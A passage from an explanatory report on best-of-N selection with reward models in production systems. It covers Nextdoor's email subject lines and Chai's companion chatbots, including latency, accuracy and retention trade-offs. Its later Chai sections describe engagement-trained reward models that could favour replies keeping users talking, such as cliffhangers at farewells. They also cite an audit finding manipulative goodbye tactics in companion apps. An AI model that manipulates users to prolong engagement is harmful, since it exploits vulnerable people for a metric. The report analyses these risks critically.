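In simulations with 24 combinations of generator, reward model and prompt collection, Adaptive N reached the average score of best-of-40 with 10% fewer generations. Jacobson and colleagues also measured the saving when delay was included, counting each second as 10 or 100 generations. Adaptive N reduced the combined total by at most 0.5% when large batches took no longer than small ones, and 2.6% when latency grew partly with batch size. The reduction was 14% to 28% when latency was fully proportional to batch size, as on a server that has to process candidates in turn. Adaptive N therefore seems most useful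 on crowded servers, though the delays were simulated and results on a live server could differ.

*AdaBoN* (2025) divides a fixed budget of draws among a group of prompts, giving more to those likely to benefit. This could suit a company that prepares thousands of emails overnight. Jacobson and colleagues point out that for a single live request, it always uses the full budget and takes twice as long as ordinary best-of-N.

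All these methods try to maximize the reward model's score. If the highest scores are unreliable, they reach a bad answer at lower cost. On the school mathematics problems in Schweisthal and colleagues' study, using a smaller N with the weaker evaluator would have saved money and improved accuracy.

### Small evaluators and cascades

Scoring takes less computation when it reuses the generator's work, as LaMDA did by rating its own replies. *HSRM* (2026) describes a separate evaluator that reads the generator's internal states. It has about 3,500 times fewer parameters than a 7-billion-parameter evaluator, yet with large generators, best-of-N was about as accurate on GSM8K with either one. Companies that buy text through an API usually can't use this method because they don't have access to the generator's internal states.

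For image generation, *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) cut inference time from 277 to 102 milliseconds by using an evaluator that reads the generator's internal representation instead of the finished image. A faster evaluator can reduce the total time this much only if evaluation takes up a large share of it. In the AIME timings, the small evaluator took 1.66 seconds of a run that lasted almost 24 minutes, so a faster one would barely shorten the run.

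A small evaluator can also be less accurate. Montgomery and colleagues found that, on AIME 2025, single answers solved 51.9% of problems and best-of-32 with the 1.5-billion-parameter evaluator solved 60.8%. Choosing the most common final answer solved 66.6%, and weighting those votes by the evaluator's scores solved 68.8%. The reasoning evaluator became worthwhile only with a budget of more than about 22 minutes per problem. Voting works when many answers end in the same number, so it helps little in choosing between subject lines or chat replies.

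A cascade uses a cheap evaluator for most outputs and calls a costly one only when the cheap one is unsure. If the cheap check costs c₁, the costly one costs c₂ and a share q of cases moves on to the second, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

Montgomery and colleagues did not test a cascade, but the time one could save can be estimated from their timings. Scoring 32 answers with the reasoning evaluator takes 3,424 seconds. If the small evaluator handled nine in ten and passed the rest to the reasoning evaluator, scoring would take about 344 seconds, which would still add almost a quarter to the time spent writing the answers.

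The costly evaluator can correct only the cases it receives. Suppose the cheap evaluator alone would accept 10 of every 100 bad outputs, eight of them with high confidence. If only low-confidence cases go to the costly evaluator, it can catch at most two of those 10, and the other eight still reach users. A team therefore has to measure how often the cheap evaluator is confidently wrong, and may want to send all high-risk topics to the costly one. The average delay can also be misleading, because most users wait briefly while a few wait much longer.

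Generators can also form a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a large one takes over if the evaluator rejects the answer. If the small model costs 10% as much as the large one, the evaluator costs 5% as much, and 40% of requests go to the large model, the average cost is 55% of using the large model every time. The saving disappears once 85% of requests go to the large model. Users whose requests go to the large model also have to wait for both models.

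### A live test in property search

Users will sometimes accept a longer wait for better results. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (Ntimane, Guedes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in the home-search chat assistant of QuintoAndar, a Latin American housing marketplace. The ordinary search system found properties, a language model scored each one from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the user's request, and the assistant showed the top five.

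This test ranked listings retrieved from a database, so the company paid for extra scoring but not for generating candidates.

From 7 April to 8 May 2026, QuintoAndar randomly assigned half of its users to the new ranking and half to the old one. The added stage made responses 4.2 seconds slower on average and raised inference spending by about 7%. The click-through rate rose by 5.3% and scheduled visits by 4.8%, both statistically significant. Users in the new group also experienced the delay, so these gains are net of any harm from waiting.

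The delay was substantial even though the system scored properties independently and in parallel. Ntimane and colleagues rejected pairwise comparison because of its cost, since 20 properties would have needed 190 comparisons. They rejected scoring the whole list jointly because it was too slow.

A separate language-model judge rated the new ranking better in 95% of 3,944 sampled cases, but users' behaviour changed far less. The two results measure different things, but the judge's ratings alone would have been a poor guide to the commercial benefit.

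People choosing a home may tolerate four extra seconds more readily than people chatting for fun, and an extra scheduled visit can be worth far more than an extra chat message. The 7% increase in spending also doesn't indicate what best-of-N would cost, because best-of-N requires generating every candidate before scoring it.

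## Randomised tests at Nextdoor: email subject lines

On Nextdoor, people post messages to others in their neighbourhood. One of the company's emails shows the user a single nearby post, and the subject line strongly affects whether the user opens the email. Nextdoor used to copy the first few words of the post into the subject line. This kept the neighbour's own wording, but it worked badly when a post started with "Hi neighbors" and got to the point later. In 2023, the company tested whether ChatGPT could write better subject lines, first alone and then with a reward model that could reject them.

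Two papers by Nextdoor staff describe the tests. Zeng and colleagues introduced the system in 2023. A month later, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the main results and added trials with push notifications and invitation emails.

### How the system picks a subject line

Nextdoor gives ChatGPT the post and a few examples, and asks it to extract the most appealing part of the text. It asks for an extract because a newly written line is more likely to contain something the neighbour never said. The system then cuts the line to ten words, because ChatGPT didn't always keep to a length limit in the prompt. Ten words did best in Nextdoor's tests of different lengths.

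The reward model then scores ChatGPT's line and the rule's line separately. Each score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the line is engaging. The email uses ChatGPT's line only if that line scores higher.

Suppose a post begins "Hi neighbors, hope everyone is well" and then describes a lost cat. The rule copies the greeting, while ChatGPT extracts "Our tabby cat slipped out on Elm Street last night". If ChatGPT's line scores 0.7 and the greeting 0.4, users see ChatGPT's line. If the post had begun with the cat, the rule's line might have scored higher, and ChatGPT's would not have been sent.

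Nextdoor's public account differs slightly from the papers. In *Unlock the value of generative AI with local data* (2024), the company says it fine-tuned ChatGPT to write the subject lines and chose among a few variations. According to the papers, the live system used ChatGPT without fine-tuning and chose between one generated line and the rule's line.

### Turning clicks into training data

Nextdoor collected its training data from live emails. For each post, one group of users received the rule's subject line and another received ChatGPT's. The line with the higher click rate counted as the winner. Zeng and colleagues left out posts with fewer than 300 sends and pairs whose click rates were less than 10% apart. This left about 50,000 labelled pairs, and ChatGPT's line won 40% of them.

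These labels come from real users and take little effort to collect, but many are probably wrong. Suppose two subject lines each go to 300 people and both have a true click rate of 5%. Each should get about 15 clicks, but the two counts would differ by at least 10% by chance in about three cases out of four. Even if one line's true click rate were 10% higher than the other's, more than a third of the labels would be wrong. Labels are more reliable for posts emailed to more people.

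The reward model was 66.85% accurate on labelled pairs. Because the labels are noisy, some of its apparent mistakes may be labelling errors, so its real accuracy could be higher. The labelled pairs also exclude close calls, which are harder to predict, so its accuracy across all pairs could be lower, though mistakes on close calls matter less.

According to the first paper, Nextdoor fine-tuned ada, a small GPT-3 model from OpenAI, as the evaluator. The second paper names GPT-3.5 but reports the same accuracy. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would shut down ada on 4 January 2024 and that customers would have to rebuild their fine-tuned versions on newer models. Nextdoor may therefore have been moving to GPT-3.5 when the second paper came out, though neither paper confirms this. The same notice lists token probabilities as a feature that OpenAI's chat interface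 still lacked in mid-2023. Nextdoor's score is a token probability, so it seems more likely that the original tests used ada.

### Results with live users

Nextdoor compared three versions of the system with the rule. The main outcome was the number of sessions, or visits to Nextdoor.

| Version | Sessions compared with the rule |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes an engaging line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a line from the post | −2.8% |
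| ChatGPT extracts a line, and the reward model can reject it | +1% |

The version with the reward model also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

Adding the reward model improved the result by 3.8 percentage points over the same kind of generator without a filter. However, 2.8 of those points only offset the harm done by ChatGPT's subject lines, which Nextdoor could have avoided for free by keeping the rule. The whole pipeline therefore improved the result by 1% over using no AI, which is the relevant figure for a company deciding whether to build one. Changing the prompt from writing subject lines to extracting them improved the result by 3.7 points, almost as much as adding the reward model.

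The results tables give no confidence intervals, so readers can't easily tell how reliable a 1% gain is. Visits vary a lot between users. If the standard deviation of visits per user is twice the mean, a test with 100,000 users in each group has a margin of error of about 1.75 percentage points, which is larger than the gain. With 5 million users in each group, the margin falls to about 0.25 points. Nextdoor had enough users to run the larger test. Its *Shareholder Letter Q3 2023* (2023) reports 40.4 million weekly active users, so a 0.4% increase across the whole network would be about 160,000 people.

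How Nextdoor defines an active user also matters when testing changes to an email. In the *NXDR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Nextdoor counted only people who engage directly on its app or website. If the 2023 count also included people who only opened an email, a catchier subject line could have raised it without bringing more people to the app or website.

### Why a weak evaluator still helped

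The reward model's accuracy was 66.85%, not much better than always choosing the rule's line, which would have been right for about 60% of the labelled pairs. Its precision and recall help to explain why it was still useful. Of the ChatGPT lines it approved, 67% had won (precision), but it approved only 37% of the ChatGPT lines that had won (recall).

If ChatGPT's line wins for 40 posts out of 100, these figures imply roughly the following:

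| | ChatGPT's line is better | The rule's line is better |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model approves ChatGPT's line | 15 | 7 |
| Reward model rejects it | 25 | 53 |

Out of 100 posts, users get a better subject line for 40 and a worse one for 60 without a reward model, a net loss of 20. With the reward model, they get a better line for 15, a worse one for 7 and the usual line for the other 78, a net gain of about 8.

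This rough count fits the live results closely. If a net loss of 20 posts lowers sessions by 2.8%, a net gain of 8 should raise them by about 1.1%, and Nextdoor measured 1%. Some of the agreement must be luck, because wins and losses differ in size and the live emails included close calls. But the count shows how an evaluator that misses most of the good subject lines can still turn a loss into a gain.

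This is possible because the default subject line is good. When the reward model wrongly rejects a good line, the user receives the subject line that Nextdoor would have sent anyway, so the company only misses a possible improvement. Those 25 false rejects would do much more harm if the fallback were a blank subject line or a refusal to answer.

There is also a simple link between accuracy and benefit:

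net gain per 100 posts = accuracy (in %) − share of posts where the default is better (in %)

Always choosing the rule's line gives an accuracy of 60% and a net gain of zero. Approving a ChatGPT line that is better raises both numbers by one, and approving one that is worse lowers both by one. The reward model's accuracy of 66.85% therefore means a net gain of about 7 posts; the table shows 8 because of rounding.

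Zeng and colleagues report an accuracy of 42.5% for a baseline without fine-tuning. By the same formula, using that baseline as the evaluator would mean a net loss of 17.5 posts, nearly as bad as sending every ChatGPT line. The general-purpose model was evidently poor at predicting which subject lines Nextdoor's users would click on, so most of the evaluator's benefit came from fine-tuning on click data.

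The same figures would be unacceptable for a safety filter. About a third of the subject lines the reward model approved were worse than the ones they replaced. The model approved 12% of the losing lines and 37% of the winning ones, so its approval raises the odds that a line is good by a factor of only about three.

### Five candidates instead of one

Zeng and colleagues also generated several subject lines with ChatGPT for each post. The best of five had a reward score 42% higher than a single candidate's, but the team saw no clear gain with live users.

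As with any best-of-N selection, the higher score alone is weak evidence that the text is better. The five candidates may also have differed little. They all come from the same post, have at most ten words and follow the same instruction, so several may contain the same sentence.

The training data could be another reason. Every labelled pair compared a ChatGPT subject line with the first words of the post, so the reward model was not trained to compare two ChatGPT lines. It could do well on those pairs by recognising posts with dull openings, which would not help it choose among five extracts from the same post.

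Drawing more candidates also weakens the veto. In the table above, the reward model scores ChatGPT's line higher than the rule's line for 22% of posts. If five candidates each had an independent 22% chance of scoring higher, at least one would do so for 71% of posts. The real increase would be smaller because the candidates resemble each other, but Nextdoor would still use the rule's line, its reliable default, less often and depend more on the reward model's highest scores, where over-optimisation occurs.

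### Running the system every day

Nextdoor generates and scores a post's subject line once, then caches the result and uses it in every email about that post, an average of about 600 emails. If the model calls for each post cost 1 cent, a million emails would cost about $17 with caching, compared with $10,000 without it. Making fewer requests also helps Nextdoor stay within OpenAI's rate limits.

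With caching, every recipient gets the same line, so the system cannot adapt it to a person's interests. A misleading line that passes the reward model also reaches about 600 people instead of one.

When a call to OpenAI fails, the system retries it. After repeated failures, it sends the rule-based subject line, which is a dependable fallback because the rule needs no language model.

Users' tastes and the posts change, so Nextdoor checks the reward model daily. It sends the rule's subject lines to one small group of users and ChatGPT's to another, then compares the clicks with the reward model's predictions. The second group has to receive lines that the reward model would reject, because Nextdoor couldn't otherwise find out which of those lines users like. Keeping the data up to date this way means that some users get worse emails.

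Nextdoor retrains the reward model if its accuracy falls by more than 10%, which seems too late. A relative drop of 10% takes the accuracy from 66.85% to 60.2%, where the net gain over the rule is practically zero. If the limit means 10 percentage points, the accuracy could fall to 56.85%, and the system would do worse than the rule before retraining. Monitoring the net gain over the default would give an earlier warning, and would also detect the default improving while accuracy stays the same.

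### Push notifications without a reward model

Nextdoor also tried generated text in push notifications, but without a reward model. The usual notification showed the beginning of the post's title and text. In three trials on small groups of users, Zeng and colleagues replaced these with text from GPT-3.5 Turbo and, after a week, measured how many people had opened the notification.

| Trial | Generated text | Opens, with the usual notification as 100% |
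|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short title and summary | 87.9% |
| 2 | Short title and extract from the post | 94.1% |
| 2 | Short title and first-person summary | 92.7% |
| 2 | Short title and question | 86.3% |
| 3 | Extracted title and extract from the post | 91.1% |
| 3 | Extracted title and first-person summary | 91.1% |
| 3 | Extracted title and question | 87.5% |

Every version did worse than the usual notification, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

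Zeng and colleagues suggest that a good summary can tell users enough that they don't need to open the post. They also think users disliked the change from a neighbour's own voice to phrases such as "neighbor asks". Some titles were wrong. The model titled a post about extra sheriff's patrols "Safe Community Initiative", and it turned "Frisco/Prosper Scanner" into "Pond Discovery: Frisco".

After the second trial, they concluded that text closer to the original post works better. The third trial, which also took its titles from the posts, gives that conclusion little support. The version with an extracted title and extracted text got 91.1% of the usual opens, compared with 94.1% for the extracted text in the second trial, though the difference may not mean much because these were separate trials.

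The comparison is also flawed because Nextdoor removed posts that mentioned subjects like race or religion from the groups with generated text, but apparently not from the control group. If people are more likely to open notifications about contentious subjects, part of the shortfall came from the missing posts rather than the generated text.

In both the push-notification trials and the email tests, a better prompt reduced the harm but did not beat the existing text. The push-notification trials don't show whether a reward model would have helped, because Nextdoor reports none that used one. If wins and losses were equally large, a reward model would produce a gain only when more than half of the notifications it approved were better than the usual ones.

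In another trial, a person replaced the evaluator. GPT-4 wrote paragraphs summarising popular posts from 20 neighbourhoods for emails inviting people to join Nextdoor, and a member of the marketing staff rewrote them. After one week, the sign-up rate was 82% of the rate for the standard invitation. After four weeks it was 99.6% of the standard rate, but by then both groups had received three further emails with the standard text. Each group was sent only thousands of emails, so the early difference could be partly chance. Years of testing had also made the standard invitation hard to beat.

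### Does the reward model protect against clickbait?

The reward model's training gives little reason to expect it to prevent clickbait, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as a "second guardrail" against it. Nextdoor labelled the line with more clicks as the winner, so a misleading or teasing subject line would count as a good example whenever it drew more clicks than the post's opening words.

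The labels could also penalise informative subject lines. "Road closed until 6 pm" may tell some readers all they need to know, so they don't open the email. A vaguer line such as "Road closed" would make them open it to find out more. The reward model would learn to score the vague line higher, even though the specific one serves those readers better.

The reward model could still reduce the number of misleading emails. Some of ChatGPT's inaccurate lines, like "Safe Community Initiative", are probably also dull and would get fewer clicks. The reward model also rejects most of ChatGPT's lines. If 5% of ChatGPT's lines were misleading and the reward model approved 22% of lines regardless of honesty, only 1.1% of emails would carry a misleading line. But a random filter that approved 22% of lines would achieve the same reduction, and 5% of the approved lines would still be misleading. If misleading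 lines were twice as likely to pass as honest ones, they would make up almost 10% of the approved lines.

Neither paper reports how many subject lines were misleading, with or without the reward model, so the model's effect on clickbait is unknown. Nextdoor could measure this effect by having people compare a sample of approved and rejected lines with the original posts, without seeing the scores or click rates, and mark the lines that misrepresent the post. If misleading lines were clearly rarer among the approved ones, the reward model would be working as a guardrail. The extraction prompt also allows a check that takes less work, because a program can reject any subject line whose words don't appear in the post. This would catch invented wording but not quotations taken out of context.

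In 2023, Nextdoor didn't treat engagement as a complete measure of quality. In the third quarter, it limited the number of notifications for some users and began to cut certain "high-engagement" ones, such as those about crime and safety, to reduce negativity. It accepted a short-term loss of weekly active users, which fell 3% from the previous quarter. A reward model trained only on clicks can't account for that trade-off, because it gives an alarming subject line a higher score if it draws more clicks. In 2025, Nextdoor again chose to send fewer notifications and emails. In its earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, the company said it was still using AI to improve its notifications, but it gave no details of the method and linked the improvement to "driving more engagement".

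## Randomised tests at Chai: companion chatbots

Chai is an app on which people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Nextdoor could fall back on a neighbour's own words, but Chai has no such default because a model has to write every reply during the conversation, so it uses best-of-N. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system and a series of live tests on the app's users.

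### Four candidates and a small evaluator

The generator was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai's researchers fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. The fine-tuned model generated four candidate replies to each message.

The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The smallest version Chai used had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the generator. In most of the later tests, the reward model's input was only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 190 words.

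Chai trained its reward model on single replies, each labelled 1 (engaging) or 0 (not engaging), rather than on pairs of replies. The score is the estimated probability that a reply would be labelled 1.

### Labels from behaviour

Chai took the labels from what users did next. Irvine and colleagues tried three signals:

- **Continuation.** A reply gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, the last reply in a conversation gets a 0 and all the earlier ones get a 1.
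- **Retry.** The app has a button that asks for a different reply. A reply gets a 0 if the user pressed it and a 1 otherwise.
- **Stars.** The app sometimes asks users to rate a reply from one to four stars, and a reply gets a 1 if it reaches a chosen number.

These labels cost almost nothing to collect. Chai Research, the company behind the app, estimated on its blog that 70 million replies a day produced 14 million retries, 6 million conversation endings and 700,000 star ratings. Nextdoor, by comparison, had about 50,000 labelled pairs in total.

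Each signal has flaws. The continuation label counts a reply as bad whenever the user stops chatting, even if they stopped because they had to leave rather than because the reply bored them. A retry is more direct evidence that the user disliked a particular reply, though some users may retry out of curiosity. Star ratings hardly distinguish between replies, because 84% of the ratings are four stars.

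In live tests, a model that predicted two or more stars lengthened conversations by 8.7% (±2.5), and one that predicted three or more lengthened them by 9.8% (±2.6). A model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2% (±2.5), which could be chance. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

Continuation looked far better than either alternative. With 12 million training examples, it lengthened conversations by 50.9%, compared with 20.6% for retries. But most of these tests followed users for only about 12 hours.

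### Which label brought people back

Chai also ran a 30-day test with four groups of new users. One group had no reward model, and each of the other three had a GPT-2 small reward model trained on a different label. The "both" label required that the conversation continued and the user didn't ask for another reply. Retention here is the share of new users still active on day 30.

| The reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
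|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

All figures are relative to the group without a reward model. If 10% of that group had still been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean that about 13% of the group with a reward model were still active.

The label with the largest gain in conversation length had the smallest gain in retention. Irvine and colleagues don't define their margins of error. If these are standard errors, the 12.6-point gap between the first two models is two to three times its own standard error and is probably real. The 5.6-point gap between the second and third could easily be chance.

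The retry rates don't explain the difference, since they fell by nearly the same amount in all three groups. One possible explanation is that some replies keep people talking without pleasing them. A reply invites an answer if it ends in a question or a cliffhanger, or if the user has to correct it. Such replies would lengthen a conversation without giving users a reason to return the next week.

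This is a problem for Chai's test procedure. The company screened reward models by conversation length and tested retention only for those that beat the previous best. A model trained only on retries would have failed that screen with its 3.6% gain in conversation length, although it improved retention twice as much as the model that would have passed.

The retention gains also grew over the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, so a one-week test would have underestimated all three.

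### More data, larger evaluators and a second generator

Chai trained GPT-2 small on between 62,000 and 24 million examples with continuation labels. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length:

gain (in %) ≈ 11.4 × log₁₀(examples) − 50.3

For 125,000 examples the formula gives a gain of 7.8%, and a test at that size measured 8.8%. For 24 million it gives 34%, but the measured gain was about 50%, because Chai had meanwhile changed the reward model's input from the last three exchanges to the last 256 tokens. That change added another 14 points, slightly more than a tenfold increase in data would. Doubling the input to 512 tokens made no measurable difference.

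Model size mattered less than the amount of data. In one test with the "both" label, the gain rose from 28.0% with 124 million parameters to 33.0% with 774 million, and was 32.8% with 1.5 billion. Irvine and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in parameters adds 5.0 points (±1.1), less than half as much as a tenfold increase in data.

The evaluator also worked with a second generator, Pygmalion, which is another fine-tuned version of GPT-J:

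| Generator | Without the reward model | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's GPT-J | Baseline | +36.9% (±2.9) |
| Pygmalion | +16.4% (±2.7) | +54.3% (±3.1) |

The reward model added 37 or 38 points with either generator, so selection still helped when the generator was better. But the two generators started from the same model and may make similar mistakes, so the result gives little evidence of how an evaluator would perform with a very different generator.

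### The 70% headline

The paper's abstract reports a gain in conversation length of "up to 70%", but none of its tables contains a figure that high. The largest gain from a reward model alone is 50.9%, and the 54.3% above includes the switch to Pygmalion. The 70% may refer to best-of-16, since adding the effect of drawing 16 candidates instead of four to the 50.9% would give about 71%, but the paper doesn't explain the figure.

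According to the abstract, this gain "translates to" a retention increase of more than 30%. The two numbers come from different tests. In the test where retention rose by 30.3%, conversation length rose by 16.8%.

Results also varied between tests of the same system. GPT-2 small with the "both" label lengthened conversations by 28.0% in one test and 36.9% in another. Irvine and colleagues warn that the mix of users changed with the time of day and year, so only comparisons within a test are reliable.

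The paper is unfinished. It gives the benefit of changing K from 1 to 2 as "X%" and the margin of error for 16 candidates as "±X%", and it still contains a note in bold to add a line about why GPT-2 did better than RoBERTa, another family of models. These gaps don't make the completed tables wrong, but nobody seems to have checked the text closely before its release.

Average conversation length also needs careful interpretation. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten or fewer messages, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few very long conversations could swing the average, so Chai left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. This makes the tests more stable, but if better replies extend a conversation from 90 messages to 110, that conversation drops out of the data and the average falls.

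### How much delay is a better reply worth?

Drawing more candidates lengthened conversations further. Conversations were 6.9% (±1.3) longer with eight candidates than with four, and 13.6% longer with 16 than with four. Chai also delayed replies on purpose, which separates the effect of waiting from that of better text. A delay of one second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and a delay of two seconds shortened them by 6.1%.

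Combining these results shows how much delay would cancel the benefit. For example, with eight candidates and one extra second, the net effect is 1.069 × 0.970 = 1.037, a gain of 3.7%. The rows from three seconds onwards are based on the assumption that each further second has about the same effect as each of the first two.

| Added delay | 8 candidates instead of 4 | 16 candidates instead of 4 |
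|---|---|---|
| None | +6.9% | +13.6% |
| 1 second | +3.7% | +10.2% |
| 2 seconds | +0.4% | +6.7% |
| 3 seconds | −2.7% | +3.4% |
| 4 seconds | −5.7% | +0.2% |
| 5 seconds | −8.6% | −2.9% |

Using eight candidates stops being worthwhile when the delay reaches about 2.1 seconds, or between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds given the margin of error on the 6.9%. For 16 candidates, the limit is about 4 seconds. Moving from eight to 16 is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.9 seconds to the delay.

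These limits may be too strict. Users in the live tests of eight and 16 candidates presumably waited for the extra text. If so, the measured gains already include the harm from that wait, and the table shows the effect of any further delay, such as when the servers are busy in the evening.

Irvine and colleagues nevertheless kept four candidates, as a compromise between quality, delay and computing cost. Computing cost may have been the stronger reason. A typical conversation on Chai had about 11 replies, so four candidates per reply meant 44 per conversation. With 16 per reply and conversations 13.6% longer, the total would be about 200, or 156 more candidates for one and a half more replies. Collecting ten times as much training data brought a similar gain without adding to the computation for each reply.

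Chai Research also reported that the gain kept rising with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but that it could not test 32 or more because the delay was too long.

The calculation uses only conversation length, which was a poor guide to retention in the 30-day test. Chai did not report how extra candidates or extra delay affected how many users came back. The limits above are too generous if slow replies drive users away for good, and too strict if users accept a short wait for a better conversation.

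### Sixteen candidates and no streaming

By 2025 Chai had moved to a larger N. In Latent Space's interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said that the company wants 16 complete replies, never just one, and that a separate reward model then compares them. As a simple example, he said such a model can learn to predict whether the user will respond.

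Chai has never streamed its replies, because best-of-N rules that out. Beauchamp acknowledged that users will accept ten seconds of generation instead of four if the reply streams, so a competitor that streams can use a larger and slower model. Chai instead uses the time it has to generate more candidates from a smaller model. It had also switched to faster software for running its models, which makes generating 16 candidates more practical than it was in 2023.

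Rejection sampling did not fully make up for a small generator. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 30-day test of three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, all using rejection sampling with Chai's reward model. Each had clearly lower engagement than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. When Chai picked one of the three at random to write each reply, engagement rose above GPT-3.5's. Mixing generators seems to have added variety that repeated sampling from one generator did not, and it required no extra candidates.

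Beauchamp said Chai also replaced its 30-day retention tests with ratings from about 5,000 users, which cut the time needed to around three hours. This lets a small team try 20 to 50 models a day. It also makes the tests a less direct measure of retention, the outcome on which Chai's labels had disagreed, because ratings collected within hours can't measure whether users return a month later.

Beauchamp is aware that ratings can reward the wrong thing. Users find it funny when a chatbot swears, and Beauchamp claimed to be able to make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear.

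### Is the evaluator a safeguard?

The labels used to train Chai's reward model don't indicate whether a reply is harmful. A reply that encourages a user's delusion gets a good label if the user keeps talking. Best-of-N also always returns one of the four candidates, so even a reward model that detected harm could not reject them all.

The continuation label can even penalise a considerate reply. Suppose a user writes "I should sleep, I have work tomorrow". If the chatbot answers "Sleep well", the user probably leaves and the reply gets a 0. If it answers "Wait, there's something I never told you", the user may stay for several more messages and the reply gets a 1. A reward model trained on enough such cases would score the second answer higher. Irvine and colleagues did not examine how their reward model scored farewells.

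*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps, including Chai. A language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The apps responded to 37% of 1,200 farewells with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

The same researchers tested these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Similarly, in Chai's 30-day test, the label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. But the audit can't show why an app gave a particular answer, so it is not evidence that Chai's reward model selected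 for manipulation.

Retention is a better target than conversation length, but it doesn't measure welfare either. A person who comes back every day may be enjoying a hobby or may have become dependent. Leaving out conversations of more than 100 messages makes it harder to tell which, because dependence would probably show up in the longest ones.

### A filter that did target unsafe replies

Chai tested a separate safety filter in 2023. *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) compared five versions of the chatbot. Some were trained on users' edits, which are replies that users had rewritten to suit themselves. An automatic classifier estimated the probability that each of 10,000 replies contained unsafe content, and the safety score is 100% minus the average of those probabilities.

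| Version | Safety score | 30-day retention, relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on literature | 50.5% | Baseline |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| The same, plus users' edits that passed a safety check | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| The same, plus all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| The previous version with a filter on its replies | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The last two versions use the same generator and differ only in the filter, a comparison that LaMDA's results lacked. The filter reduced the average probability of unsafe content from 54.3% to 37.8%, a relative drop of about 30%. Retention was about 5% higher with the filter. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, and if the margins were similar to those in Chai's other 30-day test, that difference could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the filter drove users away.

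Making the training data less safe also raised retention, from 20.6% to 27.6%. Optimising for engagement therefore does not reliably make a chatbot safer. A company that went by retention alone might keep the filter, but it would also keep the unsafe edits.

The score mostly reflects offensive language, because the classifier behind it was built to detect toxic comments. It might count a villain's insult in a role-play as unsafe but pass a gentle reply agreeing with a depressed user that nobody would miss them.

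Chai's other safety measures from that year have a similar weakness. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company screened each new character before release by running thousands of logged conversations through it, applying a safety classifier to the replies and discarding characters that seemed unsafe. To measure progress, Chai calculated the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm terms. The share fell after major updates, and the paper concludes that the model is safe to deploy. A word count can't support that conclusion, because harmful advice may contain none of the listed words.

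### Reported harm and the regulator's findings

Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), citing the Belgian newspaper La Libre, reported that a Belgian man died by suicide after talking with a chatbot on Chai. His widow believed that he would still be alive without those conversations. The reports do not establish that the conversations caused his death, or that the reward model contributed to it. Beauchamp later said, according to Fox News, that Chai had added a feature that displays a helpful text when someone discusses something that might be unsafe.

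In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published answers it had required from Chai and three other companion services, covering July to September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai stated that it used a reward model on all the models it hosted itself to prevent outputs involving child sexual exploitation, self-harm or pornography. By then, Chai was apparently using reward models for safety as well as for engagement.

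An outside partner hosted one further model and checked users' messages but not the model's replies. Chai had output checks on two-thirds of the models for which they were relevant. This figure doesn't measure the share of conversations covered, since one model may handle far more traffic than another.

The regulator did not assess how well the checks worked. Chai described the error rates of its tools only as high, medium or low, so outsiders can't estimate how many harmful replies got through. The company reported the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on trust and safety.

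eSafety's published findings include conflicting accounts of how Chai handled self-harm and do not reconcile them. eSafety listed Chai among the services that did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a message. Chai told eSafety that it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety also reported that Chai had since stopped offering free chats in Australia.

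Researchers don't know how often companion apps harm people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts shared by users of Replika, another companion app. The excerpts included harassment and content related to self-harm. Because users chose what to share, the excerpts can't show how common such replies are or whether the replies led anyone to self-harm. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes that researchers still did not know how companion platforms respond to vulnerable users in practice.

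Chai is well placed to check whether its reward model makes harmful replies more common, because it logs conversations and its A/B tests have already created groups with and without the model. Trained raters could read samples from both groups without knowing which was which, concentrating on farewells and on conversations in which the user seems distressed. If harmful replies were more common with the reward model, selection for engagement would be the likely cause, because the tests assigned users to the groups at random.

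## Operators' reports from notifications, advertising, code review and customer support

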